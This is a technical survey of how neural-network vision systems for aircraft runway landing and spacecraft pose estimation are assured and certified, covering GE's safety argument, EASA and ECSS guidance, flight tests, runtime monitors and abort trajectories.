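For correctness, the developers must show that they trained the network properly and that it meets its requirements on a separate set of qualification data. The people who develop the network must not know this data, or they could tune the network to do well on it. The checks take place twice, first on the trained network and again after it is installed on the aircraft's computer or a suitable substitute.

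Innocuity is the hardest property to show. An engineer can find a leftover test function in conventional software and either remove it or show that it is harmless. Nobody can do this with a neural network, because its learned values do not divide into parts that correspond to particular requirements.

Paul and colleagues therefore argue indirectly. The developers list every way in which the network's behaviour could endanger the aircraft, including wrong answers on ordinary images. They then control each one with a requirement on either the network or the equipment that uses its output. If the list is complete and the requirements work, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm.

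The logic is sound, but the argument depends on listing every failure condition, and Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove such a list complete for a real-world system. They name only two failure conditions for the network and state that others exist. safe.trAIn's list of AI safety concerns was similarly hard to prove complete.

### Four requirements and what they miss

The GE researchers publish four requirements as examples:

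1. The perception unit must compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline during approach and landing.
2. The network must compute the same angle whenever it receives an image that has passed the filter.
3. The training data must include all known variations, other than deliberate attacks, that can affect the network's output under foreseeable operating conditions.
4. The flight management system must announce a failure if the corrections from all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

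The first two requirements leave out the distance from the centreline. An aircraft rolling parallel to the centreline but ten metres to one side has an angle of zero, so a unit could meet both requirements without indicating a problem. They also don't specify how accurate the angle must be. These are only examples, but the intent argument is supposed to rule out incomplete requirements.

The third requirement is meant to prevent errors on distorted images, but it concerns what goes into the training data. This is not enough, because the network performed much worse at night even though the training data included 45,118 night images, about as many as for each of the other conditions. A requirement that limited error separately for each lighting condition would have exposed this problem.

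The fourth requirement deals with wrong answers that a perception unit cannot detect by itself. Paul and colleagues do not give the length of a cycle, which greatly affects how far the aircraft can drift before the system announces a failure. At ten cycles a second, an aircraft rolling at 30 metres a second and pointing three degrees away from the centreline drifts about 1.6 metres sideways before the announcement. At one cycle a second, the rate at which the simulator images were taken, it drifts almost 16 metres and leaves a runway that is 23 metres wide.

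The announcement also depends on the units disagreeing. If darkness or glare pushes all three results in the same direction, they may agree on a wrong answer, which is the common-cause failure that undermined the rail calculation. Paul and colleagues call their use of redundancy a simple illustration. They do not estimate how often the units would be wrong together, and they could not have done so with images from a single camera.

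It is also unclear what should happen after the announcement. A pilot could take over, but the version without a human needs another way to keep the aircraft on the runway, and the published requirements do not include one.

Other parts of the argument rest on the assumption that the conventional hardware and software will pass certification separately, under existing standards or the Overarching Properties. This includes the software that shrinks the camera images, which must shrink them in exactly the same way in training, testing and flight. Another assumption is that customers, engineers and regulators will agree on the foreseeable operating conditions.

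Paul and colleagues do not settle how to define an abnormal image, so developers do not yet know how to build the input filter. They also ask how to test whether a dataset is representative and how to detect a network's failures during operation. Their report therefore offers a way to organise a safety argument, but not the evidence needed to complete one.

### Learning assurance in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) puts more emphasis on how developers build and check a learned model. It calls this learning assurance, which means planned evidence about the data, training and verification. EASA (2026) also distinguishes four levels of AI by the role left to people.

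| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information automatically, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Assists a person with information or decisions |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions in cooperation with a person who oversees it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

The GE system would be Level 2 if a human can override it and Level 3 otherwise. These levels differ from DALs, which depend on what happens if the system fails. A Level 1 system that only advises a pilot could still need strict assurance if the pilot was likely to follow bad advice and cause an accident. EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", which fits the evidence from Uber's test car and from mammography.

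Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from requirements to code, and the right side runs back up through tests of increasing scope. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean extended this into a W-shaped process for learned components, which has these main steps:

1. Set the requirements for the learned component.
2. Collect, label and check the data.
3. Plan the training, including the measures of success.
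4. Train candidate networks and compare them on validation data.
5. Test the chosen network on data that played no part in training, and study its errors.
6. Convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. Test the converted network again.
8. Check independently that the team used the data correctly.
9. Verify that the component meets its requirements.

The separate test data matter because developers usually train many networks and keep the one that does best on the validation data. Repeating this selection gradually fits the network to the validation data too, so its score on them becomes too optimistic. The second test is necessary because engineers may remove parts of the network or store its values less precisely so that it can run on aircraft hardware, and these changes can alter its answers.

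The GE argument also requires separate data and two rounds of testing. The main difference is that the W-shaped process prescribes the steps developers follow, while the Overarching Properties specify what they must be able to show at the end. A developer could reasonably use the W-shaped process to produce evidence for the Overarching Properties.

He and Schumann (2024) applied EASA's objectives to a similar task, using a network to guide an unmanned aircraft along the centre of a runway. Their paper, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, combines statistical analysis with a monitor that runs during operation.

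### Daedalean's test flights in Florida

Daedalean tried the W-shaped process on a real aircraft in a joint project with the FAA. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the system, which guides small aircraft towards a runway using a single forward-facing camera. One network extracts the runway's shape from the image, and conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from it. The system does not need satellite navigation, so it could serve as a backup if someone jams the signal.

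The operating limits are much narrower than GE's. The sun must be more than five degrees above the horizon, which rules out night landings, and visibility must be more than four kilometres. The runway must have a hard surface and clear markings. The system provides guidance from two nautical miles (3.7 kilometres) to 0.3 nautical miles (about 560 metres) before the start of the runway. GE's system would take over only after touchdown, so neither safety analysis covers the last few hundred metres of the descent.

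On 31 March 2021 a pilot flew the system in a Cessna 182 along the Atlantic coast of Florida, with two FAA staff on the test team. The network's guidance appeared on a display. Some approaches were normal, while others involved aggressive manoeuvres, unusual angles or growing darkness. The camera had a fixed aperture and a short exposure limit, so its pictures were darker than what the people on board saw.

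The study's summary lists two flights and 18 approaches, although the appendix shows 20. Balduzzi and colleagues report that the system performed well and that they understood the failures. The training images included some of the runways, but none at Vero Beach Regional Airport. According to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, the system identified both runways that were in the training images and runways that were not.

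This is more convincing than a test on a single simulated runway, but 18 approaches is a small sample. Even if all of them had gone perfectly and been independent, which is doubtful for flights on a single day, the true failure rate could still be about 15%.

The out-of-distribution detector was also switched off during the flights because it was unfinished. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the W-shaped process can lead to performance guarantees for a system with a learned component, but those guarantees apply only to images that resemble the development data. The detector was supposed to check for this resemblance in flight, so the Florida tests provide no evidence that the detector works.

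### European rules and an industry standard still in draft

EASA is now turning its guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025, it responded to the EU's AI Act by publishing NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses as of September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

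NPA 2025-07 covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them, so it would not cover the version of GE's system that operates without a human. It is a general framework, which EASA plans to apply to particular areas of aviation in a second proposal. EASA planned to publish that proposal in 2026 (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*), but it had not appeared by 10 September.

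EASA's concept papers go further than the proposed rules. Issue 2, published in March 2024, gives guidance for machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. Proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026, adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and concepts. EASA accepted comments on it until 12 August. It is draft guidance and does not by itself give a Level 3 system a route to approval.

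Industry is also writing a standard for learned systems, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In 2019, the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International formed a joint committee to write it. They asked for comments on a draft in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025).

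ED-324 had not been published by early October 2026. In its annual report that June, EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development, and its working group's page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The page gives a target of June 2027 for the accompanying use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning. Until the standard is published and regulators accept it, a company that wants to certify a runway vision system will have to agree much of its method with the regulator case by case.

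## Aviation: checking a landing system's vision during flight

Daedalean switched off its out-of-distribution detector for the Florida flights, and the GE researchers did not settle how an aircraft could recognise in flight that its network had failed. Researchers have since tried several ways of judging a network's output during an approach. One compares the runway corners that the network reports with the known shape of the runway. Another adds a margin to the box around the runway, and a third examines the network's internal workings for signs that it has detected runway features. All three use versions of LARD, a public collection of runway images.

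The landing systems follow a design inspired by Daedalean's. A detector draws a box around the runway, and the software crops the image to that box. Another network locates the runway's corners. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation relative to the runway).

### The LARD images

*LARD* (2023), short for Landing Approach Runway Detection, is a dataset of mostly synthetic images, which are easier to collect than real ones. Its developers generated them from satellite imagery in Google Earth Studio, then added frames from real landing videos and marked the runways by hand. They included only airports with a single runway, although about 80% of commercial air traffic uses airports with two or more. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) is a larger version that includes airports with multiple runways.

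| | LARD | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | About 16,700 | About 110,000 |
| Synthetic sources | Google Earth Studio | Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, X-Plane, Flight Simulator |
| Real images | Some, in the test set only | None |
| Airports | Single runway | 260, most with several runways |

LARD 2.0 covers approaches from 6 kilometres to 280 metres before the start of the runway, in clear weather. Half the airports are used for training and half for testing, so a network cannot do well in testing just by memorising particular runways.

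Bougacha and colleagues also trained detectors on one source and tested them on the others. A detector trained only on images from X-Plane, a flight simulator, did well on X-Plane and poorly on the other sources. The detector trained on all five sources had the best average score. Switching from simulated images to a real camera could cause similar trouble, but LARD 2.0 has no real images to test this.

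### Checking the corners against the runway's shape

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), Valentin, Katz and colleagues borrow a method from satellite navigation. A receiver uses its measured distances to several satellites to calculate its position in three dimensions and the error of its own clock. These are four unknowns, so it needs at least four satellites. A fifth lets the receiver check whether the measurements agree with each other. If one satellite's clock is wrong, no position fits all five distances well, and the receiver raises an alarm. This method is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM.

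The vision system, developed by Stanford University and Airbus's A³, uses the four corners of the runway instead of satellites:

1. The network estimates where each corner is in the image and how uncertain the estimate is, expressed as a standard deviation in pixels.
2. The software finds the pose that best explains the four estimates, giving less weight to the uncertain ones.
3. It calculates where the corners would appear to a camera in that pose.
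4. It divides each difference from the network's estimates by the standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up.
5. If the total is above a set limit, it rejects all four corners.

A simpler case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the software knows that three marks are equally spaced along a line, and that it can fit them only by shifting or stretching the line. The marks are really at pixels 100, 110 and 120, but the network puts the last one at 132. The best fit is 98, 114 and 130, which leaves differences of 2, −4 and 2. With a standard deviation of one pixel, the total is:

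2² + (−4)² + 2² = 24

The total exceeds 10.8, which would happen in only one image in 1,000 without a fault, so the software raises an alarm. If the network had given a standard deviation of two pixels, the total would be 6 and the software would miss the error.

The check also misses errors that leave the marks equally spaced. If the network puts the marks at 100, 116 and 132, the total is zero even though two of them are wrong.

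Four runway corners have eight coordinates, and the pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation, which leaves only two independent checks. The total then exceeds 13.8 in one of every 1,000 fault-free images, so a limit of 13.8 would cause almost two false alarms a minute at 30 images a second. Reducing this to one an hour would require a limit of about 23, which would leave larger errors undetected.

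The software also cannot work out which corner is wrong when it has only four. If it leaves one out, six coordinates remain for six unknowns, with none left over for a check. Using more runway markings would help. Taking the aircraft's orientation from other instruments would also help, because the four corners would then provide five independent checks instead of two.

### What the tests showed

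Valentin and colleagues trained three networks on 10,093 LARD images and tested them on 1,261 others. The average corner error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels for the same networks with a conventional output layer. All of them ran at 30 to 60 images a second on an ordinary laptop.

To test the alarm, the researchers took one network's output and moved the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true position, imitating a mistake the network had made. The totals for these altered outputs were clearly separate from the normal ones. This is a good result for an error that distorts the runway's shape, but the published test covers only one size of error. The researchers also divided the images at random, so the same runway may appear in both training and testing. They call for further studies on real images.

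The network was slightly overconfident, so Valentin and colleagues suggest enlarging its standard deviations by about 20%. This would divide every total by 1.44. A total of 15, for example, would become 10.4 and no longer raise an alarm at a limit of 13.8. They recommend slight underconfidence because they say it makes the monitor more sensitive, but by their own explanation it makes the monitor less sensitive. Their pseudocode also reverses the final comparison, so an exact implementation would reject good fits and accept bad ones.

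### From an alarm to a limit on the error

The pose can still be wrong even if the corners pass the check. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds another part of RAIM, the protection level. This is an upper limit on the pose error that holds with a stated probability, even if a fault goes undetected. The system compares it with the largest error that is safe for the operation. If the safe limit is 20 metres and the protection level is 30 metres, the aircraft must use other instruments, even though the vision system may be working perfectly.

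The protection level depends on assumptions about which faults can happen. Without these assumptions it would be infinite, because the network could report corners that are perfectly consistent with each other but match a pose far from the true one. RAIM therefore uses a list of specific faults, each with a probability, and sets aside part of the permitted risk for combinations it does not check. For a landing system, developers would need to know how often the network misplaces one, two or all four corners at once.

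This may be harder to establish than for satellites, because the four estimates come from one network and one image. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their check weakens as the errors become more correlated. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the check can miss the fault.

### A margin around the runway

The corner check cannot work properly if the detector's box cuts off part of the runway. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues found in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) that this happens almost all the time. Their two detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, scored 97 and 98 out of 100 on the usual measure, which accepts a box if it overlaps the true one enough. When the box also had to contain the whole runway, the scores fell to 0.8 and 1.3.

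Conformal prediction uses a network's errors on known examples to calculate a margin for new ones. Zouzou and colleagues compare the predicted boxes with the true ones on a set of calibration images and record how far the runway extends beyond each side of the predicted box. For each side, they sort the n errors from smallest to largest and use the error in this position as the margin:

(1 − α/4) · (n + 1), rounded up

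Here α is the accepted probability that the enlarged box fails to contain the whole runway. The method divides α by four because the box can fail on any of its four sides. Zouzou and colleagues set α to 0.3, which allows each side a risk of 7.5%. With 999 calibration images, the margin for the left side would be the 925th smallest error on that side.

The enlarged box is then guaranteed to have at least a 70% probability of containing the whole runway. The researchers tried both a fixed margin in pixels and a margin proportional to the size of the box.

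| Detector and margin | Boxes that contain the whole runway | Average margin per side |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, fixed | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels |
| YOLOv5, proportional | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels |
| YOLOv6, fixed | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels |
| YOLOv6, proportional | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels |

All four results exceed 70%, partly because dividing the risk between the sides is cautious. But a box that cuts off part of the runway about a quarter of the time is not good enough for landing. A guarantee of 99.9% would need at least 3,999 calibration images, more than the 2,315 in LARD's test set. With that minimum number, the margin on each side would be the largest error in the calibration set, so a single bad image could make the box much bigger.

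The guarantee also assumes that the calibration images and the images in flight come from the same mix of conditions. If 90% of the calibration images show ordinary daylight and 10% show a low sun, the left margin could be too small in 2% of the daylight images and 57% of the low-sun images and still meet the permitted average of 7.5%. On an approach into a low sun, the margin would be too small more than half the time. If fog or a different camera made the errors larger than any in the calibration set, the guarantee would not apply.

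Zouzou and colleagues acknowledge that calibration and test conditions must match, but their experiment does not test what happens when the conditions differ. The margin also does not show when a particular image is unreliable, because it depends only on past errors and, in the proportional version, on the size of the box. Nor can it help if the detector misses the runway altogether, because there is then no box to enlarge.

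### Looking inside the network

EASA's guidance also asks developers to monitor how a system represents the situation internally. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026) try to do this for a network that locates runway corners, to find out whether it relies on the runway itself or on incidental details such as the colours of a particular simulator.

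The network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The individual numbers have no clear meaning, so the researchers used an algorithm to find 512 recurring patterns in them. Combining eight patterns per patch reproduces more than 90% of the variation in the numbers.

They then counted how often each pattern occurred in four of LARD 2.0's image sources. They called the half that occurred most evenly across the sources "content" and the other half "style". In the examples they show, content patterns respond to runway edges, markings and the horizon, while style patterns respond to things like rendering faults and background textures.

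The network's final step placed about 82% of its weight on content patterns, which is encouraging but does not prove the network is accurate. A version trained from scratch had a similar share, 80%, but its median corner error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the version that started from a pretrained network. Errors of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mainly along the direction of flight.

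The researchers also built a monitor that accepts an image only if enough of the useful patterns are present. It needed 34 of the 512 patterns. They tested it on crops that contained a runway and crops from the same images that contained none of the runway's corners. Given one of each, the monitor ranked the crop with the runway higher 96% of the time.

This shows that the monitor can usually detect a missing runway, which is a fairly easy task. The researchers did not test it on images where the runway is visible but the network puts a corner in the wrong place. They also did not remove individual patterns to check whether the network's answers depend on them.

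The division into content and style can also misclassify patterns. If all the sources share a feature unrelated to the runway, such as clear skies, a pattern that responds to that feature counts as content. This could happen with LARD 2.0 because it contains only clear weather.

### What each check catches

The table compares the three methods. Only the 184-metre error, the missing runway and the box margins come from published tests, and the other entries follow from how the methods work.

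| Failure | Corner check | Box margin | Internal monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far end of the runway badly misplaced | Catches it | Gives no warning | Probably misses it |
| No runway in the cropped image | Catches it if the reported corners do not fit together | Gives no warning | Usually catches it |
| Box slightly too small | Catches it if the corners no longer fit | Often corrects it | May miss it |
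| All corners shifted together | Misses it | Gives no warning | Probably misses it |
| Parallel runway of the same size | Misses it | Misses it | Probably misses it |

A parallel runway is the most worrying case. If the network finds the left runway when the aircraft should land on the right one, the four corners fit together perfectly, the box can contain the entire runway, and all the expected edges and markings are present. But the calculated pose would be wrong by the distance between the runways.

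Airports with parallel runways supply about 64% of LARD 2.0's images. The 2026 network therefore needs an input that specifies which runway to find, so the researchers paint a small coloured square in the corner of the image (red for left, blue for right and green for centre). The square makes the task solvable, but it provides no check that the network has found the specified runway or that the right runway was specified. An independent position from satellite navigation could reveal such a mistake, but it would not help if the aircraft was using vision because someone had jammed the satellite signal.

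The methods would work better together, but they would still need a check on the operating conditions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check as one of three kinds of monitor. The other two look for images unlike the training data and for signs that the model itself is failing. Dario and colleagues point out that unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error, because a network can handle some unfamiliar images and fail on familiar ones. For example, SMIRK's safety cage rejected a construction worker whom the network had correctly recognised.

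A network may also detect runways outside its operating limits. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector to find only runways for which the aircraft was on a permitted approach path. It also found 4,632 of 8,178 runways for which the aircraft was slightly outside the limits. These detections may be accurate, but another part of the system would have to recognise that the approach is not permitted.

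### Safety nets

All these checks can miss errors because nobody knows the correct answer during the flight. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studies a different aviation problem, in which developers can calculate every correct answer beforehand. Its networks take numbers such as the distance and direction of another aircraft, rather than camera images, and recommend a manoeuvre to avoid a collision.

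The recommendations come from a table that is too large for current aircraft computers. Even a heavily reduced version needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) therefore trained networks to reproduce the recommendations. They checked the networks against every entry and made a smaller table of the entries the networks got wrong. In this combination, called a safety net, the software looks in the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

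| System | Manoeuvres | Entries | Correct without the smaller table | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | Left and right turns | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 4.76 MiB |
| VCAS | Climbs and descents | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 222.83 MiB |

With the smaller table, both systems give the listed recommendation for every entry. A less accurate network would need a larger table, and in VCAS the stored corrections already take up more than 99% of the memory.

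The guarantee covers only the listed combinations of inputs. An approaching aircraft can be at any distance, so the software rounds the real values to the nearest entry. Christensen and colleagues do not prove that the recommendation is still right for values between entries. The systems are also simplified; HCAS, for example, assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. A full-scale version would have far more entries and need considerably more memory.

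Developers could not build a safety net like this for a runway camera, because there are too many possible images to check and no table contains the correct answers. GE's runway network uses images of only 128 pixels, but if each pixel can have 256 shades of grey, there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible images.

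## Space: locating another spacecraft from camera images

A spacecraft that approaches a satellite to dock with it, repair it or remove it from orbit must estimate the satellite's pose (position and orientation) relative to the camera. This is much the same task as the runway systems perform. Engineers call the approaching spacecraft the chaser and the satellite the target. A dead satellite is a non-cooperative target. It sends no position data, so the chaser has to rely on its own sensors.

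Most current methods use a neural network. According to *NeRF-based Visualization of 3D Cues Supporting Data-Driven Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2025), engineers usually generate many training images from a computer model of the target, train the network on the ground and upload its learned values to the chaser. In many designs, the network finds known points on the target, such as the corners of a solar panel, which serve the same purpose as the corners of a runway do for a landing aircraft.

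### What is different in orbit

There is no air in orbit to scatter sunlight, so lit surfaces can be glaringly bright while shadows are almost black. Reflections change quickly if the target is tumbling, and the bright Earth may fill the background.

Engineers also have hardly any real images to train on. *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* (2024) calls it impractical to collect images from space that are labelled with the correct pose. The rail project safe.trAIn could not show that its synthetic images were close enough to real ones, but railway engineers can at least collect real images at the track. *Robust Multi-Task Learning and Online Refinement for Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2022) describes the problem as much harder in space than in driving, because testing in orbit is expensive.

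The network has to run on hardware that can survive in space, which is usually slower than computers on the ground. Radiation can also change a learned value by flipping a single bit in memory. A ground station can typically communicate with a satellite in low orbit for only about ten minutes at a time, and a signal to Mars takes several minutes to arrive. Engineers can upload a new network if the camera degrades, but they cannot replace the lens.

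### The Stanford and ESA competitions

Stanford University and the European Space Agency (ESA) held their first pose estimation competition in 2019, using a dataset called SPEED. It contained 15,000 synthetic images of Tango, a satellite from the PRISMA mission, and 300 "real" images of a model of Tango in a laboratory. *Satellite Pose Estimation Challenge* (2019) reports that most of the 48 teams did worse on the real images than on the synthetic ones. *Computer vision tasks for intelligent aerospace missions* (2024) adds that the 300 images covered too few poses and lighting conditions for a thorough test.

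The organisers therefore built SPEED+ for a second competition in 2021. It has about 60,000 synthetic images for training and validation, and 9,531 laboratory images of a half-scale model for testing. Of the laboratory images, 6,740 "lightbox" images use diffuse light to imitate sunlight reflected from the Earth, and 2,791 "sunlamp" images use a strong lamp to imitate direct sunlight.

For each image, the competition added the relative error in position to the error in orientation:

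error = |t′ − t| / |t| + 2 · arccos |q′ · q|

Here t is the target's true position relative to the camera, and q is its true orientation, written as a unit quaternion (four numbers that describe a rotation). Their estimates are t′ and q′. If the target is 10 metres away, a position error of 20 centimetres adds 0.02, as does an orientation error of about 1.15 degrees. The organisers averaged the errors over all images and counted an error as zero if it was too small for the laboratory to measure.

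Dividing the position error by the distance is sensible, because a chaser needs more precision as it gets closer. Adding the position and orientation errors together is less useful for a safety argument, because a good position estimate can offset a poor orientation estimate.

Entrants received the laboratory images without the correct poses, and some used them for training. *Spacecraft Pose Estimation Based on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) describes a network that estimates the poses itself and then trains on the estimates that seem reliable. This is legitimate if the competition allows it, but a score on images the network has trained on is weak evidence of how it would handle its first images from orbit. Stanford trained its own network on several related tasks at once, hoping it would learn features that look alike in synthetic and real images.

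### Results since the competition

Church and Nikolian (2026) report the best recent result in *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation*. They adapted a large general-purpose vision network with 840 million parameters, without training it on the laboratory images. Its mean orientation error was 1.17 degrees on the lightbox images and 1.56 degrees on the sunlamp images, compared with 1.75 and 2.66 degrees for the previous best results they know of. If the docking point is two metres from the target's centre, the new errors shift its estimated position by about four to five centimetres.

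An average error can hide a few dangerously large ones, however. An average of 1.17 degrees could mean that every estimate is about one degree off, or that one in 200 is off by 180 degrees and the rest by less than 0.3 degrees. A mission would need to know which is true. The published scores may also be somewhat optimistic, because researchers have compared methods on the same 9,531 images for five years.

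Church and Nikolian also ran the network on a small computer whose processor family has flown in orbit. One pass took 0.134 seconds, and the board drew 32 watts. But their best accuracy comes from combining three networks, each run on four rotations of the image. Running the twelve passes in sequence would take about 1.6 seconds. A chaser closing at five centimetres a second moves only eight centimetres in that time, so the delay may be acceptable. The power draw could be a bigger problem on a small satellite.

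There is much less evidence from orbit. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) reports an in-orbit test of a neural network that controlled a spacecraft's orientation while keeping a sensor pointed away from the Sun. The network's behaviour closely matched the ground tests. This is encouraging for control networks, but the engineers ran the comparison after the flight, using the actual starting conditions. The network also did not have to interpret images of another spacecraft, the task where training on synthetic images is most likely to fail.

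### The European handbook and its status

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) writes common standards for ESA, national space agencies and industry. Its existing software standards do not fit machine learning well, as Hedegaard explains in *Advancing the European Space Industry with AI*. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, 2024) is a first attempt to address this. According to ESA's *Machine Learning Qualification Handbook*, Airbus led the working group, whose members also came from ESA, the French and German space agencies and several companies.

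On data, ECSS recommends that developers:

- define the operational design domain and check that the images cover it, including the worst lighting;
- record where the data came from and every change made to them;
- keep a separate test set, use it only once, and put no artificially altered copies of images in it;
- check the data again whenever they change.

ECSS accepts that space projects will often have to use synthetic and laboratory data. It notes that temperature and lighting in the laboratory can differ from those in space, and that it is difficult to assess how representative synthetic images are. It sets no threshold for how representative the data must be, so a developer who follows its advice could still have the problem that the 2019 competition exposed.

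For verification, ECSS lists tests with noise, unfamiliar inputs and deliberately flipped bits. Like EASA, it advises developers to repeat the tests once they have adapted the network to the onboard computer. It also recommends monitoring after launch, and gives the example of an image sensor that wears out until its pictures are too dark for the network to find the docking target. Engineers should be able to upload a replacement network and run it alongside the old one before the spacecraft relies on it.

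All of this guidance is advisory. CEN/CLC's *Space engineering. Verification guidelines* (2021), the European edition of another ECSS handbook, states that it contains no requirements and "cannot be made applicable". If it conflicts with the corresponding standard, the standard takes precedence. ECSS standards do contain requirements, which a customer can make binding by writing them into a contract. For machine learning, the handbook leaves each project to define its own standards.

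A binding standard may follow the handbook. As of October 2025, ECSS (2025) listed a standard for machine learning software, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, as "in production or planned". ESA has also run a project on verifying machine learning, meant as a step from the handbook towards an industry-wide standard. One of its three use cases was vision-based navigation. The EU project SAFEXPLAIN has worked on satellite docking.

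### People, missions and debris

ECSS assigns software to a criticality category from A, the strictest, to D. The category depends on the worst effect of a failure and on whether hardware, other software or an operating procedure can prevent that effect.

| Worst effect | Severity | Category without a safeguard | Category with a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, loss of a crewed spacecraft, loss of the system, severe environmental damage | Catastrophic | A | B |
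| Loss of the mission, major damage to another spacecraft | Critical | B | C |
| Major degradation of the mission | Major | C | D |
| Minor degradation of the mission | Minor | D | D |

A chaser that hits a crewed station may kill people. Fragments from a collision with a dead satellite put nobody in immediate danger, but they can threaten other spacecraft for years. ECSS puts severe environmental damage in the same class as death, so the software requirements for removing debris can be as strict as those for docking with a crewed station. If a chaser only photographs the target from a safe distance, the mission may lose nothing but pictures when an estimate is wrong, and the same network could then be in category C or D.

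The ECSS handbook does not cover category A, the category for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Its rendezvous example rates a collision as catastrophic, so a network without a safeguard would be outside the handbook's scope. A safeguard lowers the network to category B, but a software safeguard must meet category A requirements. The most demanding evidence is then required for conventional code, which engineers already know how to verify.

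Crewed missions must meet additional safety rules. The International Space Station's partners normally require that no two failures together can cause a catastrophe. A second copy of the network would do little to achieve this, and ECSS advises more broadly, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". It does suggest voting between several networks, but as protection against flipped bits, which are random hardware faults.

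### Checking the distance

The safeguard in the rendezvous example is a safety cage around a network that estimates the distance to the target. A Kalman filter, a conventional algorithm, uses earlier measurements and the known motion to predict the range in which the distance should lie. If the network's estimate falls outside that range, the chaser can ignore the network and use its other sensors, or perform a collision avoidance manoeuvre.

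Suppose the chaser is 20 metres from its target and closing at five centimetres a second. A second later it should be 19.95 metres away, so the filter can easily reject a network estimate of 24 metres. A gradual error is harder to catch. If the estimate drifts by one centimetre a second, it will be wrong by three metres after five minutes, and a filter that gets its measurements from the network may drift with it. The filter therefore needs an independent source, such as a laser rangefinder.

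ECSS also suggests using a function that measures distance to switch on the safety cage only when the chaser is close to the target. That function must not depend on the network either, because if the network overestimates the distance, the cage could stay off when the chaser needs it.

### Hold points, keep-out zones and aborts

A train can reach a safe state by stopping. A chaser can also stop relative to its target, but both keep orbiting the Earth at several kilometres a second, so it matters where the chaser stops. It needs little thrust to hold a position directly ahead of the target or behind it on the same orbit. If it is holding 10 metres above the target and its engines fail, it will be almost 400 metres behind after one orbit.

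Mission planners divide an approach into stages separated by hold points, where the chaser waits until controllers or onboard software allow it to continue. They also define a keep-out zone around the target, which the chaser may enter only with permission and along an approved path. The zone around the International Space Station is a sphere with a radius of 200 metres.

The hold point has to allow for errors in the estimate. If the network may overestimate the distance by up to 5%, a chaser that stops at an estimated 200 metres could actually be about 190 metres away. To keep it at least 200 metres away, planners should set the hold point at an estimated 210 metres or more. Waiting there gives time to compare the network's estimate with other sensors, which is a better check than collecting more images of the same view.

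For each stage, the planners also prepare an abort trajectory, a path that takes the chaser away safely. The simplest abort is to switch off the engines. Suppose that a chaser approaches from behind in a straight line at speed v. For a target in a circular orbit, the standard equations of relative motion give its path after the engines stop:

forward movement = (v/n) · (4 sin nt − 3nt)

height gained = (2v/n) · (1 − cos nt)

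Here t is the time since the engines stopped, and n is the rate at which the target circles the Earth, about 0.0011 radians per second in low orbit. The forward movement peaks at about 0.48 · v/n, when cos nt = 3/4. A chaser moving at five centimetres a second gets 22 metres forward in 11 minutes and rises about 23 metres in that time. It then falls behind, and after one orbit it is more than 800 metres behind its starting point.

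If this chaser stops its engines 100 metres from the target, it will therefore not come closer than about 78 metres, even if its network estimated the distance as 90 or 110 metres. The abort works without an estimate of the target's pose or a working engine. This is also why chasers approach slowly. At 50 centimetres a second, the chaser would move forward 217 metres.

This protection disappears near the target. From 20 metres away, the drifting chaser would pass only about 13 metres above the target, measured centre to centre, and a long solar panel could be in the way. From a few metres away, it would probably hit the target. To avoid a collision at these distances, the chaser has to retreat under power, which requires working thrusters and an estimate of its own orientation.

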